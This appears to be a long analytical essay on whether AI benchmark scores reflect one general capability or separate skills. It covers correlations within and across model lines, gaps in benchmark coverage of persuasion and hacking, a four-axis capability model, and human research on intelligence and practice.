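Forecasts about power usually concern the next release of a model that people already use, for example whether a release that codes better than the current one will also be more persuasive. The correlations in a benchmark table can't answer this, because they are calculated across many different models. A model line is the series of successive releases of one developer's model, such as GPT or Claude Opus. Two skills can correlate almost perfectly across models even if, within every model line, one falls whenever the other rises.

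### Nine models in three lines

Suppose that three developers have each released three models, with these scores for coding (first number) and persuasion (second number):

| Line | First release | Second release | Third release | Correlation within the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 24 | 24, 22 | 28, 20 | −1 |
| B | 50, 54 | 54, 52 | 58, 50 | −1 |
| C | 80, 84 | 84, 82 | 88, 80 | −1 |

Each release gains four points in coding and loses two in persuasion. Across all nine models, however, the correlation is 0.98.

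The gaps between the lines cause this. Neighbouring lines are 30 points apart in both skills, while the changes within a line are only a few points. The sum Σxy in the correlation formula has a part for each:

Σxy = 5,400 (between lines) − 48 (within lines) = 5,352

r = 5,352 / √(5,496 × 5,424) = 0.98

If persuasion gained two points with each release instead of losing two, the correlation across all nine models would be 0.998. Nobody could tell 0.98 from 0.998 in real data, even though persuasion falls with each release in one case and rises in the other.

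Suppose the developer of line C announces a model that scores 92 in coding. A straight line fitted to all nine models predicts a persuasion score of 89, but line C's past scores suggest 78.

A similar reversal appears on a real leaderboard, though among groups of models rather than model lines. *BenchScope* (2026) examined two tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH (high-school mathematics) and MuSR (soft reasoning). Their rank correlation is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54). In that subset, an average of the two scores would correlate with each score at only √((1 − 0.64) / 2), or 0.42, so a combined ranking would be a poor guide to either skill.

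*BenchScope* attributes most of the reversal to a different mix of model sizes in the subset. But controlling for size only changes the subset's correlation from −0.64 to −0.63. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, which the paper also allows for. The narrow interval around −0.64 does not account for this kind of problem, because it covers only chance variation in sampling models like those 188.

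### People compared with themselves

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. In most intelligence research, they test many people once or twice and then describe the result as the structure of the mind. Peter Molenaar objected in a 2004 manifesto that such data can't reveal how any one person works unless the process being measured is "ergodic". Hamaker and Schuurman explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025) that an ergodic process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for everyone. If both conditions hold, testing many people once gives the same statistics as testing one person many times.

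Model lines meet neither condition. Developers release new models precisely in order to change the averages, and they have different priorities.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a correlation within groups has the opposite sign to the correlation across them. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give speed and accuracy as an example. People who respond faster on mental tests are generally also more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. The paper also describes simulations by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a single factor could still adequately fit the differences between people. One strong factor across models is therefore compatible with several separate dimensions of change within a model line.

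Real people show a milder version of this. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, ran the experiment with 101 adults and nine tests that Gignac and Szodorai describe. The tests covered working memory, memory for events and the speed of comparing figures or strings of characters. One of their measures shows how evenly the nine tests contribute to the first dimension, with a maximum of 3 if all contribute equally:

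| What the correlations describe | Average value (maximum 3) |
|---|---|
| Differences between people | 2.93 |
| Changes within a person over about 100 sessions | 2.08 |
| The same changes without slow trends, such as gains from practice | 1.06 |

Practice raised scores on many tests over the six months, and this shared rise looked like general ability. Without it, little of the general factor remained. For almost all of the tests, a formula based on differences between people predicted how a person's scores varied from day to day no better than guessing that person's own average.

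The pattern isn't limited to intelligence. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes research by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people, but negatively over time in a few individuals, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

The comparison with people has limits. Genes differ between people but stay the same within a person, so they can produce a correlation across people without producing one over time. Size and training data, however, differ both between model lines and from one release to the next. A cause that makes one developer's models better than another's at many tasks may well make each new release better at them too. Correlations within model lines could therefore be much closer to those across models than Molenaar's argument suggests, but this needs checking for each skill.

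Ruan and colleagues found that capabilities rise steadily with compute within model families. Those families contain base models of different sizes instead of successive releases, so the finding doesn't settle how skills change from one release to the next. A new commercial release usually also changes the post-training, which causes much of the uneven effect on skills.

### Krakauer's 39 models

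In April 2026, Krakauer published the most direct attempt to track the general factor over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models that seven organizations released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most scores came from the developers' own reports, and 58% of the model-benchmark pairs have no score.

The main analysis uses the 19 models with results on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science). The first principal component of the scores explains 90% of the variance, and the second explains about 7%.

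Release date accounts for a lot of this, explaining from 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) to 72% (on GPQA Diamond). To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept each model's distance from that line. A positive value means the model scored above the trend for its release date. In these adjusted scores, all ten correlations are still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explains 77% of the variance, enough to be retained under parallel analysis.

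This is good evidence that the positive manifold isn't just a result of comparing GPT-3.5 with models released two years later, but it is weaker evidence about any one line. If all three lines in the nine-model example release on the same three dates, removing the trend over time leaves every line A model 30 points below average in both skills and every line C model 30 points above. The correlation rises from 0.98 to exactly 1 because the adjustment removes the trade-off within the lines and keeps the gaps between them.

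The adjustment can also remove real progress in general capability, because later models have better data, algorithms and post-training. Zhu (2026) makes this point in *One Capability or Many?* about a similar analysis of a larger and newer sample. That sample covers 96 frontier configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting, on twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026.

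Before the adjustment for date, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance they explained together. Afterwards it accounted for 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the drop could be large or zero. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, which cut the sample from 96 rows to 89, the share before adjustment was 90.2% and the drop was 24 points. If such a small change in the sample can move the share by 16 points, neither figure deserves much trust. Still, every pair of benchmarks in this sample correlated positively, and the first principal component explained 79% of the total variance.

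### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also claims that the factor has weakened. He divided his models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
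| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, developers first followed one recipe, training bigger models on more text, so all skills rose together. Reasoning models then gained more on tasks that reward a long search for the answer, such as competition mathematics, than on tasks that reward broad recall, and the general factor fell from 92% to 64%.

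That last figure comes from four models. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would by chance give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer concedes that nobody can test the result statistically. The second component's reported eigenvalue of 1.88 must also be on an inflated scale, because the total variance of four tests is 4 and a first component of 64% takes up 2.56, leaving at most 1.44 for the second.

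Saturation could produce the same decline. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the gaps between them become small and noisy, and the correlations fall even if nothing about the models' abilities has changed. Krakauer treats a benchmark as no longer separating models once scores exceed 90%.

He has a better case for an earlier and smaller decline. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that release date can't explain this, because models within a period come out only months apart. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so progress over time had about twice as long to inflate the correlations in the second period, where the factor was stronger.

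Seven models is also a very small sample. The average correlations behind these two shares are about 0.89 and 0.72. With seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.89 is 0.42 to 0.98, and for one of 0.72 it is −0.07 to 0.96. An average of ten correlations is somewhat more precise than one, but all ten come from the same seven models.

When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on four benchmarks stayed above 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He found a statistically significant break in early 2024, but he acknowledges that the usual test isn't reliable here because each step adds only one model to the previous set.

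Krakauer's "great rotation" is also smaller than its name suggests. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis turns the weights of the first component by 6.4 degrees, which leaves them nearly the same (the cosine is 0.994), and the change depends on that one model. Krakauer reads it as a sign that models have begun to leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, but the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools, so they provide little evidence for this.

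Zhu's sample is more useful for judging the trend, because it has many more models and dates from well after reasoning models arrived. The first component explains 79% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, including tests of professional and agentic work, so the general factor doesn't seem to have broken down. The two studies used different benchmarks, so comparing them can't show whether it has weakened slightly.

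### Trade-offs that arithmetic produces

Krakauer's other argument for specialization comes from the residuals. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that greater capability in one area means less in another.

Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. His first component gives the five tests nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing a component with nearly equal weights leaves residual correlations that average about −1/4, as in the earlier example with five tests.

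The individual residual correlations are more informative than their average. MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond (+0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (+0.53), but correlations between a benchmark in one pair and a benchmark in the other go as low as −0.80. Some models seem relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution. However, these patterns describe only the 10% of the variance that the first component does not explain.

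Parallel analysis doesn't keep a second component, but this result means little because no second component could have passed. Random data of the same shape gives a threshold of 1.48 for the second eigenvalue, and all the eigenvalues after the first add up to only 0.5.

Krakauer also reports that, among four benchmarks, four of the six pairs had negative residual correlations in both the second and third periods, and the other two pairs changed sign. Because the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, their average residual correlation has to be close to −1/3. Most pairs will therefore be negative in any period, and some are bound to have the same sign in both.

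When the scores are adjusted for release date, however, all ten correlations are positive. The lowest is +0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, so a model that is good at school arithmetic for its release date tends to be good at graduate science for its date too. The residuals do show specialization, but only as a difference between models. We would need scores from successive releases of the same model line to show that a developer gave up one skill to gain another.

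### Many entries from a few base models

Larger tables reduce the problem of small samples less than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues warn of "pseudo-replication" on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned versions, merges (which combine the parameters of several models) or quantizations (compressed copies) of a few base models. Counting these entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and lets the most popular families dominate the estimated structure.

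A formula from survey research gives an idea of the size of the effect:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of entries, m is the number of variants per base model, and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same base. Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries from 100 base models, with 40 variants each, and ρ is 0.9. The effective sample is then 4,000 / 36.1, or about 111. The formula strictly applies to averages, but the effective sample for correlations shrinks in a similar way.

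Researchers don't agree on what counts as a separate model family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts 285 models into 170 families. It treats Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, as separate families on the grounds that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. That is sensible for a study of scaling, but the two models share their initial training, so 170 overstates the number of independent cases.

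Benchmark scores are correlated even between models from different developers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) measures how closely two models' scores move together when the sample of benchmark questions changes. Within a model family, the median correlation ranges from 0.44 on GSM8K to 0.83 on both TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For models from different providers, it is 0.50 on the combined score, so many of the same questions are evidently hard for models from competing developers.

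A wide range of release dates makes this worse. Epoch AI suggests the range helps explain some high correlations for FrontierMath and time horizons, even though current models differ on both.

An analyst could also compare each of these variants with its own base model instead of with the whole leaderboard. A base model and its fine-tuned versions form a small model line, in which each version differs from the base by one known change. The comparison could therefore show which skills tend to change together.

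### What changes from one release to the next

OpenAI's models rise steadily on Krakauer's general score, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14, GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o scores 86 and o1-preview scores 100. The general score is a sum of five benchmark scores, so it can rise even if a skill measured by one of them stalls or declines.

Text prediction, one of the most basic skills of a language model, probably stalled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while many other skills improved. The evidence is an imperfect comparison of the two models' perplexity figures.

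Training experiments from 2025 and 2026 show decline more clearly, because they test the same model before and after a known change. For example, mathematics training made Gemma worse at BoxNet and made the larger models in *Scaling Behaviors* worse at logic puzzles.

These declines fit what Burnell and colleagues warned in 2023, that a change which improves one ability might impair others. Their evidence came from differences between 29 models and couldn't establish this, but the later experiments can, at least for small open-weight models and narrow training.

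Commercial releases may have fewer such losses, because developers train on many kinds of task at once and can test for a decline and repair it before release. They will mostly repair the skills they measure, though. A developer would quickly notice that its new model had become worse at coding but could easily miss a small decline in the ability to negotiate.

Declines are hard for outsiders to find in published scores. Krakauer's table has few results for late models on HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, because developers no longer routinely report those older tests. IFEval, the test of following instructions, has scores for only four of his 39 models. If a skill declined after developers stopped reporting its benchmark, the table would have an empty cell instead of a lower score. Even when both releases have scores, the tests may have used different prompts, tools or effort settings, which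 could explain an apparent decline. Comparisons under the same conditions are more useful, such as one between two versions of GPT-4o in persuasion.

### What a within-line study would need

At a minimum, researchers need to give the same tests to every release in several model lines, under the same conditions and at about the same time. Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't provide this comparison between an older and a newer model. The older releases have to remain available, and the tests have to include skills such as persuasion, which the usual tables leave out.

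The tests also need questions at many levels of difficulty. Schmiedek and colleagues adjusted how long each person saw the material in their memory tests, so that nobody started near zero or a perfect score. Models differ far more than people do. A test that separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 will probably be too easy for any model released in 2026, so a study over several years would need either a large bank of questions or tasks with no maximum score.

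Measurement error is a bigger problem for changes than for levels. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two releases has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. A single comparison would not reliably detect the two-point losses in persuasion in lines A, B and C, though it would easily detect the 30-point gaps between the lines. Repeating each test many times and combining evidence from several lines make small changes easier to detect.

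*Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a suitable way to combine it. The method gives each individual its own starting level and estimates one slope for the changes within all of them. For the nine models, it would give a correlation of −1 instead of 0.98. But its precision is limited. In one of the paper's examples, 11 people each completed four blocks of a visual search task, and the estimated correlation between speed and accuracy was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.66 to −0.07. A study of 11 model lines with four releases each would be about as imprecise, and few developers have released many more than four comparable models. Krakauer's table has 11 models from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI, spread over several product lines.

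The analysis would have to account for trends over time, as Schmiedek and colleagues did with practice, because two skills that both rise steadily will correlate strongly within a line even if they rise for unrelated reasons. A better test is whether a release with an unusually large gain in coding also has an unusually large gain in persuasion. The steady rise is still useful for predicting whether the next model will be more persuasive, whatever the cause of the rise, as long as the developer keeps training in the same way.

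To find the cause, researchers would have to control the training. They could train one copy of a base model on coding and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both for persuasion and hacking. They would need several base models, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same mathematics problems. They would also have to keep the tests out of the training data and choose their analysis in advance, since anyone who compares dozens of skills across dozens of releases will find some that fell by chance.

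## Which skills the benchmarks leave out

A comparison of successive releases can only track skills that someone has tested, and the general factor has the same limit. Most of the benchmarks used to estimate it cover mathematics, coding, exam knowledge and computer work. A skill that brings power could have little in common with these, and the factor would still look just as strong.

### How the choice of tests shapes the factor

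Take the four tests from the earlier example, in mathematics, coding, science and reading, which all correlate at 0.8. Their first eigenvalue is 3.4. Then add a persuasion test that correlates at only 0.2 with each of them. The two components that involve the new test have eigenvalues that solve

(3.4 − λ)(1 − λ) = 4 × 0.2²

which gives 3.46 and 0.94. The first component accounts for 3.46 of a total variance of 5, or 69%. That is slightly more than the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found in their 591 models, and most readers would call it a strong general factor. But the loading of persuasion is only 0.30, so the component explains 9% of the persuasion test and 84% of each of the others. Because the second eigenvalue is below 1, the Kaiser criterion would keep a single factor.

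Now suppose researchers become more interested in persuasion and add more tests of it, which correlate at 0.8 with one another and at 0.2 with the four academic tests.

| Persuasion tests | First component's share of all variance | Share of each academic test it explains | Share of each persuasion test it explains | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 84% | 9% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 16% | 1.62 |
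| 4 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 2.60 |

Every row uses the same models. With four academic tests and four persuasion tests, the "general" component is an average of academic and persuasive skill, and a second component that contrasts the two accounts for about a third of the variance.

In a large table, one unusual test makes even less difference. If 132 benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.8, the first component would account for 80.2% of their variance. Adding one persuasion test that correlates at 0.2 with each would lower that share to 79.6%, and the component would explain about 5% of the new test's variance.

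### What the main tables contain

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any sorting by subject is rough, but 17 test knowledge, reading or everyday reasoning, ten test coding and machine learning, and eight test mathematics. Another seven involve office or computer work, six are games or puzzles, three involve images or design, two test hacking and one tests writing. The subjects of the other five (LMCA, DTBench, CL-bench, CL-bench Life and Surface Evolver Bench) aren't clear from their names.

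BenchPress, the method for predicting missing scores, uses 133 benchmarks. More than half test tool use and other agentic tasks (26), mathematics (23) or coding (21). The version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analyzed has only the six text benchmarks listed earlier.

| Skill | ECI (59) | BenchPress (133) | Open LLM Leaderboard (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
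| Hacking | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy against an opponent who adapts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts leave out the five ECI benchmarks with unclear names. Even if one of them tested persuasion, it would be only one of 59 columns.

Some benchmarks test skills close to the missing ones. Chatbot Arena, in the BenchPress table, has people vote on which of two answers they prefer, but a model can please voters without changing anyone's mind. The ECI includes chess puzzles and puzzles from an undisclosed game. These require thinking about an opponent's replies, but solving a set position is easier than outwitting someone who adapts over a long contest. The ECI also includes questions about physical common sense and a test of predicting physical events from images, but neither requires the model to move anything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list robotics and embodied agents, along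 with audio and speech, among the areas still untested, and say it is an open question whether their method would work there.

The ECI's coverage of hacking is thin. Its two hacking tests are Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In ExploitBench, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to write an attack that uses it. A real attacker also has to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still has room for the best models to improve their scores.

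According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", so Epoch added 34 to build a separate index for hacking. This index can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not whether hacking ability has kept pace with general capability over time, because the method scales every field's index to rise at the same overall rate as the general one.

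*On the Measure of a Model* uses the term "stability" for the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent capability as a whole. In its example, a robot built to play handball and badminton fails at polo. The paper proposes instead to average performance over a representative sample of all the tasks that matter. The main tables can't provide such an average for persuasion or physical action because they include no sample of those tasks.

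### Why some skills rarely get a column

Cost is probably the main reason benchmarks leave out some skills. Developers now report dozens of results with each release (40 language benchmarks for Qwen3.5, for example), and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Tests on people cost much more. A persuasion test, for example, needs new human listeners for every model. At 500 listeners per model, testing the 84 models in the BenchPress table would require 42,000 people. If about 30% of them changed their minds, each model's score would still have a standard error of 2 percentage points.

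The analysis leaves out tests that few models have taken. The BenchPress table includes a benchmark only if at least eight models have scores on it, so an expensive test with results for only seven would be excluded, whatever it measured. In the August 2026 update, requiring a minimum number of scores per model and per benchmark cut the number of benchmarks from 712 to 253.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* also explains that the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests with Elo ratings, which rank players by their wins and losses against one another. Elo ratings are a natural way to score debates, negotiations and games, so this rule tends to exclude skills that involve an opponent. Such skills can still be included, because a win rate against a fixed opponent lies between 0 and 1. BenchPress also accepts a few Elo ratings as they are.

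Most benchmarks need answers that a program can check. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, because the check can serve as the reward, so the skills that are easiest to benchmark are often the easiest to train. If the separate-skills view is right, this alone would make benchmarked skills look more unified than AI skills are in general, because developers would be training most of the skills that benchmarks cover and fewer of the others.

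Benchmarks are also narrower than the work they imitate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that most have focused on fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. One exception is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The article says more tests of this kind are likely, perhaps as repeated case studies. We may learn more about power from them than from any exam, but a case study of one model can't be correlated with other benchmark scores. Estimating a loading would require running the same test on several dozen models.

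### Tests that models pass and tests that they fail

A benchmark is useful to a factor analysis only while models get different scores on it. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds to some capabilities more than others and only over a limited range. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models best near that level of difficulty and poorly elsewhere. Spreading the questions over many levels widens the range but leaves fewer at each level, so the results are noisier.

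Under the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, a benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a five-point gain in capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. With 100 questions, the standard error at 95% is about 2 percentage points, so the gain from 95% to 98% would be hard to distinguish from luck.

In 2026, older hacking benchmarks understated the difference between the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of them, so some commentators doubted that Mythos Preview was a real advance. Epoch AI found that scores on many of these benchmarks were close to the maximum, and that newer, harder ones, including ExploitBench, showed a large gap between the two models. Some of the early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Anyone who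 had correlated hacking with general capability using only the older tests would have missed much of this difference.

Saturation can make a skill look less closely tied to the general factor than it is. It also leads developers to replace old reading and common-sense tests with harder ones in coding, mathematics and agentic work, so the tests shift toward the skills that developers are currently improving.

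However, tests that people find easy and leading models fail make news, and researchers deliberately build them. In July 2026, Epoch AI presented EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The models played reasonably well at first but showed little sign of learning from experience. Tests like this weaken the general factor because their results don't fit the usual pattern, whereas the preference for cheap tests with checkable answers tends to strengthen it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

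Epoch AI reports that models have improved at the puzzles from the undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. This is some evidence for the single-ability view, at least for puzzles.

The interest in failure hasn't filled the gaps in the table, either. In June 2026, Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks, which covered agentic work, hacking, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. The last three subjects widen the range, but they don't involve persuading anyone or handling objects.

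### Four axes in place of one

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* placed groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on a single scale like the ECI's. The lab warned that matching experts on that scale meant matching their accuracy on a particular set of closed questions, and said it wanted to add more axes.

A single scale of capability and difficulty cannot account for how both people and language models score on ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond. Skilled people without special training score 98% on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 22% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. On a single scale, these scores mean that the puzzles must be the easier test. But many language models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles, which would make the puzzles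 the harder test.

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four axes. It gives each test-taker, human or AI, four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and predicts

expected score = f + (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here f is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the a values are the weights each ability gets on that benchmark. On a four-option exam f is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty scores 62.5%. Because the weighted abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, as many real plans presumably do, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

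The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one ability. The comparisons with people date from late August 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, predicting physical events from images | Probably above the average person, below experts |
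| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Below people, but no leading model has taken the defining tests |

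None of the four axes corresponds to persuasion, hacking or physical skill, which is unsurprising because the lab used much the same benchmarks as the ECI.

The lead in science is also narrower than the scores suggest. Models have scored above the human groups there since 2023, and on the chemistry questions about hazardous knowledge, the best model scores 81% while people with doctorates in the field score 43%. But the lab concludes that such tests reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

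### How far to trust the four axes

The four-axis version predicts scores much better than a single scale. The lab left out each score in turn and added up the log probability density each version gave it. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one (standard error 33), and about 191 higher than with three (standard error 14).

Part of the improvement over a single axis comes from including people in the table, because a single scale can't fit their scores on easy puzzles. There are only about 50 human scores, though, so they probably don't explain all of the improvement. The result is fairly good evidence that models differ along more than one dimension, but the dimensions could still be related, and the same models could lead on all four.

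Scores fill only 6% of the cells in the table, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The human figures can rest on very few people. For example, on the hardest problems in MATH, the "expert" is one student who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the "skilled generalist" is a doctoral student in computer science who doesn't especially like mathematics.

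With so little data, the answer depends partly on where the fitting procedure starts. Six of ten runs gave the comparisons in the table. The other four found the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but placed people much lower on the agentic axis. Those four runs imply that the best models will soon pass every human group at agentic work but are still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

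Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab first required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members, but the runs still produced different axes. They produced the same axes only after the lab also assumed that each release in a model line would probably improve on the one before, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap. Test results can override this assumption, but many recent models have few results. If a release has no scores relevant to an axis, its estimated ability on that axis rises largely because the lab assumed it would, so these estimates can't show whether skills improve together within a model line.

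## General intelligence and domain experience in human experts

Arguments about AI often borrow from research on people, as Alexander's did when he started from IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern Spearman found that is known as the positive manifold. It is much less settled whether the same general ability still matters for someone who has spent twenty years on a single skill, and the answer depends heavily on which people the researchers include.

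### Job performance and restricted samples

Personnel psychologists use "general mental ability" to mean roughly what an IQ test measures. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on how well it and other measures predict job performance. According to Sackett (2023), Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, although the average correlation before any corrections was only 0.28. The squared correlations imply that general mental ability accounts for 26% of the variance in job performance with the corrections and 8% without them.

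Part of the difference is a correction for measurement error, because two supervisors often rate the same employee differently. The rest is a correction for range restriction, the tendency of a correlation to shrink when a sample leaves out part of the population. Take eight applicants for a job:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
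| Skill at the job | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, ability and skill correlate at 0.76. If the firm hires only E, F, G and H, the correlation among its employees is exactly 0. A researcher who saw only the employees might conclude that ability was useless, even though every employee is better at the job than every rejected applicant.

The loss is usually less complete. If skill rises with ability along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, selecting people by ability changes a correlation r to

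r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

where u is the standard deviation of ability in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the whole population. With normally distributed ability, a correlation of 0.5 in the population becomes 0.33 in the top half, 0.23 in the top 10% and 0.18 in the top 1%. The line is just as steep in each group. An extra point of ability still goes with the same average gain in skill, but there are fewer points of difference to work with.

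To correct for range restriction, psychologists need to know how restricted the sample was. Suppose performance ratings have a reliability of 0.6. Correcting for that alone raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36. Raising it further to 0.51 requires assuming that applicants' test scores vary about 1.5 times as much as employees' scores.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had overestimated how much hiring narrows the range of test scores. Many studies test employees whom the employer chose by some other method. If an employer hires the better half of applicants by interview, and interview results correlate at 0.4 with test scores, the standard deviation of test scores will be only about 5% lower among employees than among applicants. If the employer hires the better half by the test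 itself, it will be about 40% lower. Correcting both kinds of study for the larger reduction makes the test seem to predict job performance better than it does.

Their revised estimate was 0.31, or about 10% of the variance. Sackett gives 0.22, or about 5%, for data from this century. They still consider hiring tests useful. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology reported in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor.

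*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range corrections for studies of current employees and rejects the claim that the true figure is much lower. People with low scores may never apply for a demanding job, or may leave it early, which would narrow the range even if the employer never used a test. Other critics object that the lower estimate doesn't account for job complexity. Both sides accept the correction formula but still disagree about how narrow the range of employees' scores was, which many of the old studies didn't record.

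All the estimates are positive, so general ability seems to help people at work. But the estimates average over ordinary employees in many occupations and provide little evidence about the best people in any one occupation.

### What practice explains

The psychologist Anders Ericsson made the best-known case against explaining expertise by general ability. In 1993 he and two colleagues proposed that differences in skill largely reflect years of deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. For example, a pianist practises deliberately when she repeats a difficult passage while a teacher corrects her, but not when she plays favourite pieces for friends.

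Ericsson thought that general ability helps beginners but that experts acquire mechanisms that gradually replace it. For instance, a chess expert may recognize a position that a beginner has to work out. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 2007 article in which Ericsson and two co-authors claimed that IQ and expert performance don't correlate at all in fields such as chess, music, sports and medicine.

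Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim about practice in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined 157 estimates from studies with more than 11,000 participants. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, restates the results:

| Domain | Variance in performance explained by practice | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
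| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | Less than 1% | Less than 0.10 |

Overall, practice explained about 12% of the variance in performance, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). A later correction to the paper changed the numbers slightly. Measurement error hides some of the effect of practice, but Macnamara reports that practice explained well under half the variance across a wide range of assumptions about that error.

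The percentages in the table describe differences among the people studied. If every surgeon in a hospital has trained for ten years, years of training explain none of the differences between them, even though surgeons need that training. Range restriction therefore affects estimates for practice just as it affects those for ability. The unexplained part is not necessarily due to general ability, since it also includes the effects of coaching, motivation, starting age and luck.

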